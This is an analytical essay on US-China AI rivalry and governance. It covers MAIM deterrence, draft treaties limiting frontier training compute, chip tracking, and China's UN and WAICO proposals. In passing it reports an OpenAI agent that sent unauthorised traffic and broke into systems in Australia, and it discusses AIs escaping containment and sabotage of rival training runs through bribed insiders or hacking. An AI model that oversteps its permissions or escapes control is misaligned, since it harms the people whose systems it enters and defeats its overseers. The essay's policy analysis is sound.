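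The usual reply is that China will push ahead whatever the United States does, and Bauschard himself accepts that America cannot stop while China continues. There is some doubt about how hard China is racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag of one or two years in models while seeking an advantage by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster. On that account, Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, so an American lead alarms them less than Katzke and Futerman's argument implies. American companies would then have room for more safety work. But the essay dates from November 2025, and Chinese leaders may have reconsidered now that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

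A short lead in models may also decide less than either side of this dispute assumes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has researched more than ten general-purpose technologies, notes that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. Ding grants that AI could differ, especially if recursive self-improvement accelerates. If AI follows the same pattern, Beijing has less reason to strike at an American lead and Washington has less reason to take risks for one.

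Chinese critics see a contradiction in asking for cooperation while trying to widen the gap. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, says that Amodei wants China's help in pacing AI while using restrictions on chips, computing power and models to hold it back. The plan is not strictly contradictory, because the lead allows the Americans to slow down. But it is unattractive to China, which would accept limits on its AI and get no relief from the chip controls. Fudan University, in a critique of an earlier Amodei policy essay, adds that his proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. They do, since a company that sells frontier models gains when its Chinese competitors lack chips. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not identify a flaw in it.

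### Washington's rejection of global regulation

Trump gave his position on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, in a speech to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). He called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said that the United States led the world in it. According to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* has the same wording, but Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because "globalist" points to international rules,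 while "robust" would also cover strict domestic ones.

In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed very careful management. Prokerala notes that the circulated excerpts included no new order, bill or rule to be withdrawn. His administration had already accepted some oversight. In September it issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies. According to Amodei, the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump seems willing to accept outside checks on companies, as long as no international body can hold back American development.

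The case for staying ahead starts from the belief that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain far more than the second. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Vice President JD Vance had argued at the Paris AI summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it takes off, and that authoritarian regimes were already using stolen AI for military and surveillance purposes. If these claims hold, a global rule that slows American companies is dangerous even if it is meant for safety, because governments that steal technology are unlikely to obey it.

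The administration cooperates with other countries mainly to protect its supply chain. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and secure supply. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists Japan, South Korea, India and Britain among the signatories. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, are not on the list, so the declaration leaves out two of the most important chokepoints in chip production.

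Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the belief that countries should give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that this makes sense only if leads last, rules seriously slow innovation, and going faster makes a country safer overall, and he disputes all three assumptions. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He also doubts that going faster makes a country safer, because he expects unregulated systems to spread dangerous abilities to adversaries and small groups, and eventually to escape control.

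Abiri's first point is a serious problem for anyone who gives up lasting protections for a temporary advantage, though a gap in test scores doesn't translate directly into months, and a small gap can still matter if the next advance comes quickly. His second point has weaker support because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Trump can also answer that he has not abandoned every safeguard. The criticism applies less directly to Amodei, who wants to give up speed for safety. But he needs a lead to do that, and one that disappears within months would give him little time to slow down.

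### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, describes a situation in which no great power dares to seize dominance through AI because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

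In this argument, a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else gives its rivals strong reasons to stop it before it succeeds. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to overpower its rivals. The rivals also have the means to stop the project, because frontier AI depends on large data centres, steady power and many employees, all of them open to attack. A state that understands this should expect its bid to fail and should not make it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this situation.

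The ladder of escalation starts with espionage. A rival could then secretly sabotage the project, for instance by bribing or blackmailing an insider to tamper with a model, or by hacking the training process so that it produces a disappointing one. The paper compares this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres, which the paper says will probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

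The threat can keep the peace only if each side can detect a rival's bid for dominance in time to disable it, and the rival believes that it would. Both sides need a shared idea of which projects are intolerable, or ordinary commercial AI could draw an attack. They also need to understand the steps of escalation in advance, so that neither mistakes a strike on a data centre for the start of a general war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore recommend that states discuss these limits, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

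The comparison with nuclear weapons holds only in part.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it damages | Cities and armed forces | A training run, a data centre or its power supply |
| How a state learns of the trigger | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Intelligence services judge progress inside companies |
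| What keeps the balance stable | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to attack |

Sabotage does less damage than nuclear war, so a threat of it is easier to believe, but also easier to carry out by mistake. A harder problem is that MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Nuclear powers hide their missiles in submarines so that nobody can destroy them first, which makes both sides safer. Under MAIM, a state that protects its data centres equally well removes the threat that was supposed to restrain it. Yet every developer has good reasons to improve its security, if only to keep thieves and terrorists out.

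MAIM also fits badly with the pursuit of a large lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would provoke countermeasures from China. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, it assumes that states will respond when a rival approaches decisive power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang infer from this that the threat of sabotage can restrain them all, and Katzke and Futerman that the powers need to cooperate before any of them is tempted to resort to sabotage.

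### Seeing a rival's progress in time

The more decisive superintelligence seems, the better rivals must be at detecting a bid for dominance if they are to deter it. Suppose a state values dominance at ten times what it would lose by being caught and sabotaged. On average, it gains by trying unless the chance of being stopped is above 91 percent. If it values dominance at a hundred times that loss, the chance must be above 99 percent to deter it.

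The longer a secret programme runs, the more likely spies are to discover it. If they had a 20 percent chance of discovering it each month, a figure invented for illustration, they would have about a 98 percent chance of finding it within eighteen months. If AI helped to shorten the programme to three months, that chance would fall to about 49 percent. Amodei believes that AI has already begun to speed up AI research.

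The OpenAI incident suggests how hard it is to interpret what a frontier project is doing, even from inside. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, and could also mistake a runaway agent's cyberattack for deliberate sabotage by a rival state.

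Supporters of MAIM can answer that spies do not need to follow every experiment. A bid for dominance would probably need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be difficult to hide. A state could watch for those signs while its agents looked for evidence inside the companies. This approach works best while training remains large and concentrated. Once training is over, copies of the weights could be almost anywhere, so destroying the original data centre would achieve little.

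A Chinese developer might train its model on rented chips in Malaysia, and an American strike there would hit a third country and perhaps servers used by many unrelated customers. A cyberattack could be more selective, but the attacker would first have to work out which chips the developer was using.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor international cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence, over a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They argue that a race would increase the danger of nuclear conflict and leave less chance for safety research to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right about that, a much less certain threat would be enough to deter a rival, and states would have less to lose by showing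 one another what they are building.

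## The case for a verified treaty limiting frontier AI

Some researchers want the United States and China to limit frontier AI together, with enough inspection that neither has to trust the other. Barnett and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the full text of a treaty that would halt development, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project has proposed a joint slowdown called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence to 2040. The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would stop development only if auditors found it too dangerous.

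### Why stop together

The argument starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intended. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code written line by line, and nobody can read the resulting weights well enough to say why the model made a particular choice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that companies are therefore not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and that a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction. They say even a ten percent chance of extinction is far above the risk governments accept from nuclear plants.

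The ten percent figure is a matter of opinion, since nobody can measure such a risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at ten percent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller has less reason to accept a halt, though a halt would also delay AI-designed weapons and mass unemployment.

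Amodei's safety work has to be done while the United States is still ahead. A joint limit would remove that deadline, because China would be stopping too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore starts with the United States and China and then tries to bring in everyone else.

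### What the draft treaty bans

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or do anything that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a technical body under it. The technical body can change a limit for thirty days in an emergency, but a lasting change needs the consent of both powers.

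Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the customary 10²⁶ threshold and a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report its plans in advance, open its code and data to review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

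Scher and colleagues set the limit low because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and they want some margin in case better methods make small runs more dangerous. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Setting a ceiling below what countries already have is unusual, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did so, requiring its members to scrap dozens of warships.

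Article VIII would restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Under Article IX, each government would punish forbidden research at home, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies together employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

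### Registering and tracking the chips

Article V requires members to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two eight-chip servers in one building would not have to be registered, but three would. The American rule on rented chips applies from 758 H100s, about 47 times as many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴, so an unregistered owner could easily evade the reporting rule but could evade the ban only slowly.

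Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and put them in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips, but could keep using them remotely. Article VII requires continuous checks on what the chips are doing, and if inspectors cannot tell what they are doing, the chips must be switched off.

Article VI extends the tracking back to the factory. Plants that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production to prevent a member from stockpiling chips for a breakout, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, and sales to outsiders would be denied by default. China could then buy many of the chips that BIS now withholds, in return for accepting inspections. Sales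 of chipmaking tools would still need the approval of the whole Executive Council, so Washington could keep blocking sales of ASML's best machines.

### Inspections, violations and withdrawal

Article X allows up to 20 surprise inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The inspections need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on each country's spies and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum.

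Under Article XI, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand extra monitoring, the surrender of chips or sanctions. Here too, the United States or China could presumably block a decision against itself. Article XII therefore lets any member act alone as a last resort, through cyber sabotage, chip seizures or military strikes, whether or not the target has joined. The attacker must say publicly what would end the action and may not annex territory. Other members agree not to retaliate.

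This is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that a treaty would set out the grounds for an attack. But Beijing seems very unlikely to accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre as lawful enforcement, even if the treaty allowed it.

Article XIII provides for tests of permitted models to show whether the limits need to change, and Article XIV provides for amendments and a review every three years. The treaty has no end date. Under Article XV a country may leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it first gives up or disables its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with such strict terms for leaving, and a great power that had decided to race might refuse to comply with them.

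### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, told as a story about the years up to 2040 in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence by ten years from 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, describes a scenario in which an American president proposes joint regulation in the late 2020s, as AI progress gets out of control. China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side opens its chip factories and whitesites to the other's auditors, and equipment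 at the sites shows what the chips are being used for. Preparing that equipment would take one or two years.

The AI Futures Project expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be found. If China has about two million H100-equivalents today, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 30,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. Even so, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly.

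In the story, companies train stronger models from the early 2030s under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause, when the models are about as capable as the most brilliant people. These AIs work on alignment in data centres built to stop them from escaping, while people and other AIs watch them. Development towards superintelligence restarts soon after 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned. Astral Codex Ten favours waiting until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure.

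Plan A and the draft treaty differ most on whether anyone should build human-level AI before solving alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that such systems could be aligned or controlled well enough to do trustworthy alignment research, and would stop development well before human-level AI. The AI Futures Project calls a complete and permanent pause Plan S, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten warns that during a long halt the agreement could collapse, a hidden project could succeed, or better technology could let almost anyone train a dangerous model. There is little direct evidence for either position because nobody has tried to contain a human-level AI or enforce a long halt.

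### A treaty that waits for danger

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. Developers whose training runs exceeded a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

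Oversight would begin when the treaty took effect, but a halt would come only if the auditors found serious danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft imposes a halt immediately, while Plan A schedules a pause for when AI reaches a preset level of ability. A treaty with a conditional halt should be easier to sign, because a government that thinks the danger is remote gives up little by agreeing to stop if the danger appears.

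Scher and colleagues object to any plan to wait and pause later, because developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. By the time auditors noticed it, a dangerous model might already exist, and controlling its copies would be much harder than controlling its training. OpenAI was slow to understand its own agents in 2026, which suggests that outside auditors could be slow too. A conditional treaty would be safer if it set its trigger well below the level of ability that its members fear.

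### When a limit should end

A limit on training compute gives alignment researchers time to work and societies time to prepare, but it does not make AI safe. Members of a treaty that sets such a limit therefore need a way to decide when they have done enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None contains a definition of the success that would end it. Their exit terms mostly cover how a member may leave before the goal is reached.

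A fixed end date for the treaty is easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not the risk had fallen, and companies could spend the last years preparing to race again. A council of experts could judge the risk more directly, though governments might reject its verdict. Waiting for a long period without AI accidents would show little about stronger systems that the treaty had prevented anyone from building. It would also give someone who wanted the limit to continue a reason to stage an accident.

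Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members could respond before an outsider overtook them.

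The rule for handling disagreement among members matters a great deal. Under Finke's plan, a government eager to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to expire. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would instead let either power keep the limit in place indefinitely by refusing to raise it.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Finke |
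|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Treaty takes effect | AI reaches the level of top human experts | Auditors find unacceptable risk | Treaty takes effect |
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; restricted research | Shared ceiling on ability, then a pause | Audits of large training runs, then a pause | Ceiling on training compute, raised in steps |
| Parties | United States and China, then as many others as possible | United States and China, with others as observers | Countries in a network of AI safety institutes | NATO members and China |
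| Duration | Unlimited | Pause from the mid-2030s to about 2040, or longer | As long as the risk is unacceptable | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Exit | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse; 12 months' notice to leave | Confidence that AI is aligned | Auditors find the risk acceptable | Agreed safety conditions; four months' notice to leave |

### What the limits would cost

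Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting the industry and ending the American lead. But they argue that people could keep using today's models and develop specialised ones, for instance in medicine. That would preserve many benefits, but not any discoveries that need a more capable general model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people must avoid the risks to get the benefits. In Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The government supports everyone else with a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year. This growth is only a forecast, and Kokotajlo's reply does not help the case for the stricter treaty, which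 would ban the AIs that produce it.

A treaty that concentrates chips in monitored buildings and tracks researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and openness about how governments use them. These safeguards would be easier to enforce in some member countries than in others.

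### Better algorithms

A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. At the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without permission. At the fastest rate he cites, the same reduction would take little more than a year. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own.

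The drafters would therefore restrict research as well as chips, although they call doing so "normally a bad idea". A ban on research would probably slow progress, since most researchers obey the law and need employers. But the drafters were writing in 2025, when they thought existing models could do little to advance AI research. If Amodei is right that this has changed, interviewing human researchers would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to check what existing models were working on, which is much harder and which the drafters had hoped to avoid.

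### Countries outside the treaty

Countries that refused to join could keep developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that join, and denying chips to those that do not. Sanctions would follow, then force if a country seemed close to superintelligence. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

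Most countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea withdrew and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A country trying to build frontier AI would have a harder time getting the equipment, as long as the treaty's members controlled the chip supply and building it still took thousands of chips. Taiwan is a particular problem because it makes most of the chips but is unlikely to be a party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under a special arrangement with the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

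### Whether anyone would sign

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the people who wrote Plan A individually put its chances at only 3 to 15 percent. They also estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Friedman complains that the plan assumes the political change it most depends on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what chips are doing, but gives them no procedures for making decisions. The AI Futures Project says only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

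Scher and colleagues also accept that neither Washington nor Beijing would sign their treaty now. They suggest that the two governments start with a joint declaration and secure communication between officials, then give advance notice of large training runs and test inspection methods. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles one of these early steps but doesn't limit either side's AI.

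## China's case for governance through the United Nations

The Chinese government also wants international rules for AI, but its official proposals deal mainly with who should write them and who should benefit. It wants every country to have a say, with the United Nations as the main forum, and poorer countries to get the means to use AI. It regards American technology restrictions as a problem that governance should solve. The UN now has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and in July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create a separate organisation in Shanghai.

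### Beijing's argument

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS released its second round of chip controls. In it, China says that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to the chip controls. On safety, it proposes that people keep control of AI, that governments test systems according to their risk, and that countries discuss a new international institution within the UN framework.

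The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has 13 points, most of them about spreading AI through data centres, shared data, open-source software and training. On safety, it calls for assessing risks, sharing information about threats and responding jointly to emergencies, but it sets no limit on training AI models. At the conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials presented WAICO as a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the "main channel", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

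The argument for including everyone starts from the number of countries now left out. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI governance efforts outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of them. *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, says that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, with developing countries badly under-represented. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar point in Shanghai in July, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

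The OpenAI agent's break-in in Australia lends this argument some support. Australia, a rich American ally, learned of it late, and a poorer country might never have found out. Governments that help to write rules also have more reason to follow them. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, Washington and Beijing would instead set the terms first, then deny chips to any country that stayed out.

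China's claim that development is a right rests on the unequal distribution of AI. The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. A country with almost none that accepted limits on AI would be giving up future benefits to its hospitals, schools and industries to reduce a danger that others created. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent, because the countries that renounced nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. That bargain would be harder to copy for AI, because inspectors can tell a power reactor from a warhead, but the same chips, and sometimes the same model, can be used for both medical care and hacking.

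Beijing's third claim is that one bloc's technology restrictions are a failure of governance, because they let a few states make rules that other states can neither vote on nor appeal. The BIS rule of November 2026 is a good example, because it also restricts chip shipments to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which are under no American arms embargo. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all three among WAICO's first signatories. Supercar Blondie is an unlikely source, but the article's regional totals match those in news reports.

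Chinese writers present this as a choice between two systems. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises a Chinese institute's contrast between an open, development-focused approach led by Beijing and an American one of export controls and exclusive groups. The contrast is too simple, because governments have long restricted sensitive exports without consulting buyers, and China does so with rare earths. But erratic American policy has helped Beijing. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* cites changing rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models and suggests that China might look like the steadier partner.

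### Why Beijing would not slow down

In September 2026, when Amodei published his plan to pace frontier AI development, Beijing rejected the calls to slow down. The refusal fits its position on development, because China would stay behind for longer if everyone slowed by the same amount, and Amodei's plan would not ease the chip controls.

A slowdown would also delay what Beijing has promised other countries. In July Xi pledged to balance development with security. He also pledged that over five years China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 of them. These figures come from an AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026).

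None of this rebuts the safety argument for slowing down. An equal right to build a system does not make a country safer if that system escapes control. The objection is also weaker against a joint limit that comes with access to chips, such as the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, than against Amodei's plan.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is outside the UN system, which fits poorly with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel for AI governance. But a smaller body of willing members can start sooner than one that waits for 193 governments.

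No country had formally announced that it would join WAICO before the signing on 16 July, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Ten of the 29 first signatories are African and twelve, including China, are Asian. The others include Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, namely Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, 2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not among the countries named in these accounts, so WAICO consists of one frontier AI power and many countries that buy or borrow the technology.

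China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily's text of the decision, 2026), making China the first member to ratify it (Yicai's report on the foreign ministry's briefing, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Russia Became a Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two. In the week after China ratified, its foreign ministry was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) had reported after the signing that members were still settling its leadership and governance.

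The planned work of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is modest. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of communications authorities that includes Russia's, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. Klerk.ru adds joint research, education and help in coordinating national strategies. Neither account mentions any power to inspect data centres, limit training runs or punish members.

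Standards can still matter a good deal without a treaty obligation. If WAICO's members adopted the same tests for AI models, a developer that wanted to sell in all of those countries would have a reason to pass them. But a developer whose main customers are in America or Europe could ignore them.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up both of its new bodies without a vote on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not join. The secretary-general proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them.

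The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and writes a yearly report that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Its work resembles that of the UN's climate panel. The Panel covers only non-military AI, which leaves out the danger of military escalation. It cannot demand companies' test results or inspect their computers, so its knowledge of the newest models depends largely on what developers choose to publish.

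The secretary-general picked the first 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The two Chinese members are Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The two American members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

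The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that companies, researchers and civil society can also attend. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, and asked the Panel to present its annual report at the meetings. Governments use the Dialogue to compare their policies and discuss cooperation. Its co-chairs summarize the discussion, but their summary is not binding and the meeting cannot adopt rules.

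### How the United States voted

The United States used to work through the UN General Assembly on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. That July it co-sponsored China's resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote.

American policy changed under Trump. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, Russia and many American allies, voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

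That charge is strange, because the body's reports may not tell governments what to do. The United States presumably fears that an agreed scientific account will become the first step towards rules. This happened with climate change, when the UN panel published its first report in 1990 and governments signed a convention two years later. The vote also suggests that Washington is more isolated here than on chip controls, where Japan and the Netherlands have adopted their own restrictions.

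### Differences among Chinese experts

Official texts leave open what governments should do when a system becomes dangerous. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, proposed in September 2026 that countries agree on shared terms for risks and on levels of response, instead of fixed red lines that no system may cross. His proposal is close to the official preference for matching oversight to risk.

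Such a scheme would let governments start before they agree on what to ban. It might, for example, require a warning to the other government if an agent entered a foreign computer without permission, and require the developer to shut the agent down if it copied itself across many networks. Officials in both countries would at least mean the same thing by "loss of control" when they spoke in an emergency. But a scale of responses takes effect only after an incident. Somebody would also have to decide which level the incident had reached, and a government embarrassed by its own company would be tempted to choose a low one.

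Some of China's best-known scientists want firmer limits. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, met Western colleagues in Beijing and joined them in a statement on red lines for AI. It said, among other things, that no AI should help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

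The position these scientists endorsed is much closer to that of treaty supporters than to Beijing's Action Plan. Their signatures are evidence against the assumption that concern about loss of control is a Western idea, or one that Chinese experts raise only to slow American companies. But the scientists do not speak for the Chinese government, and their signatures do not show that it would accept a halt.

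### Binding force and Beijing's interests

Critics of the UN route usually object that the UN cannot compel states to act. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, can each veto any attempt to enforce a limit on themselves. A UN body could help with smaller states but could do little about the US-China rivalry.

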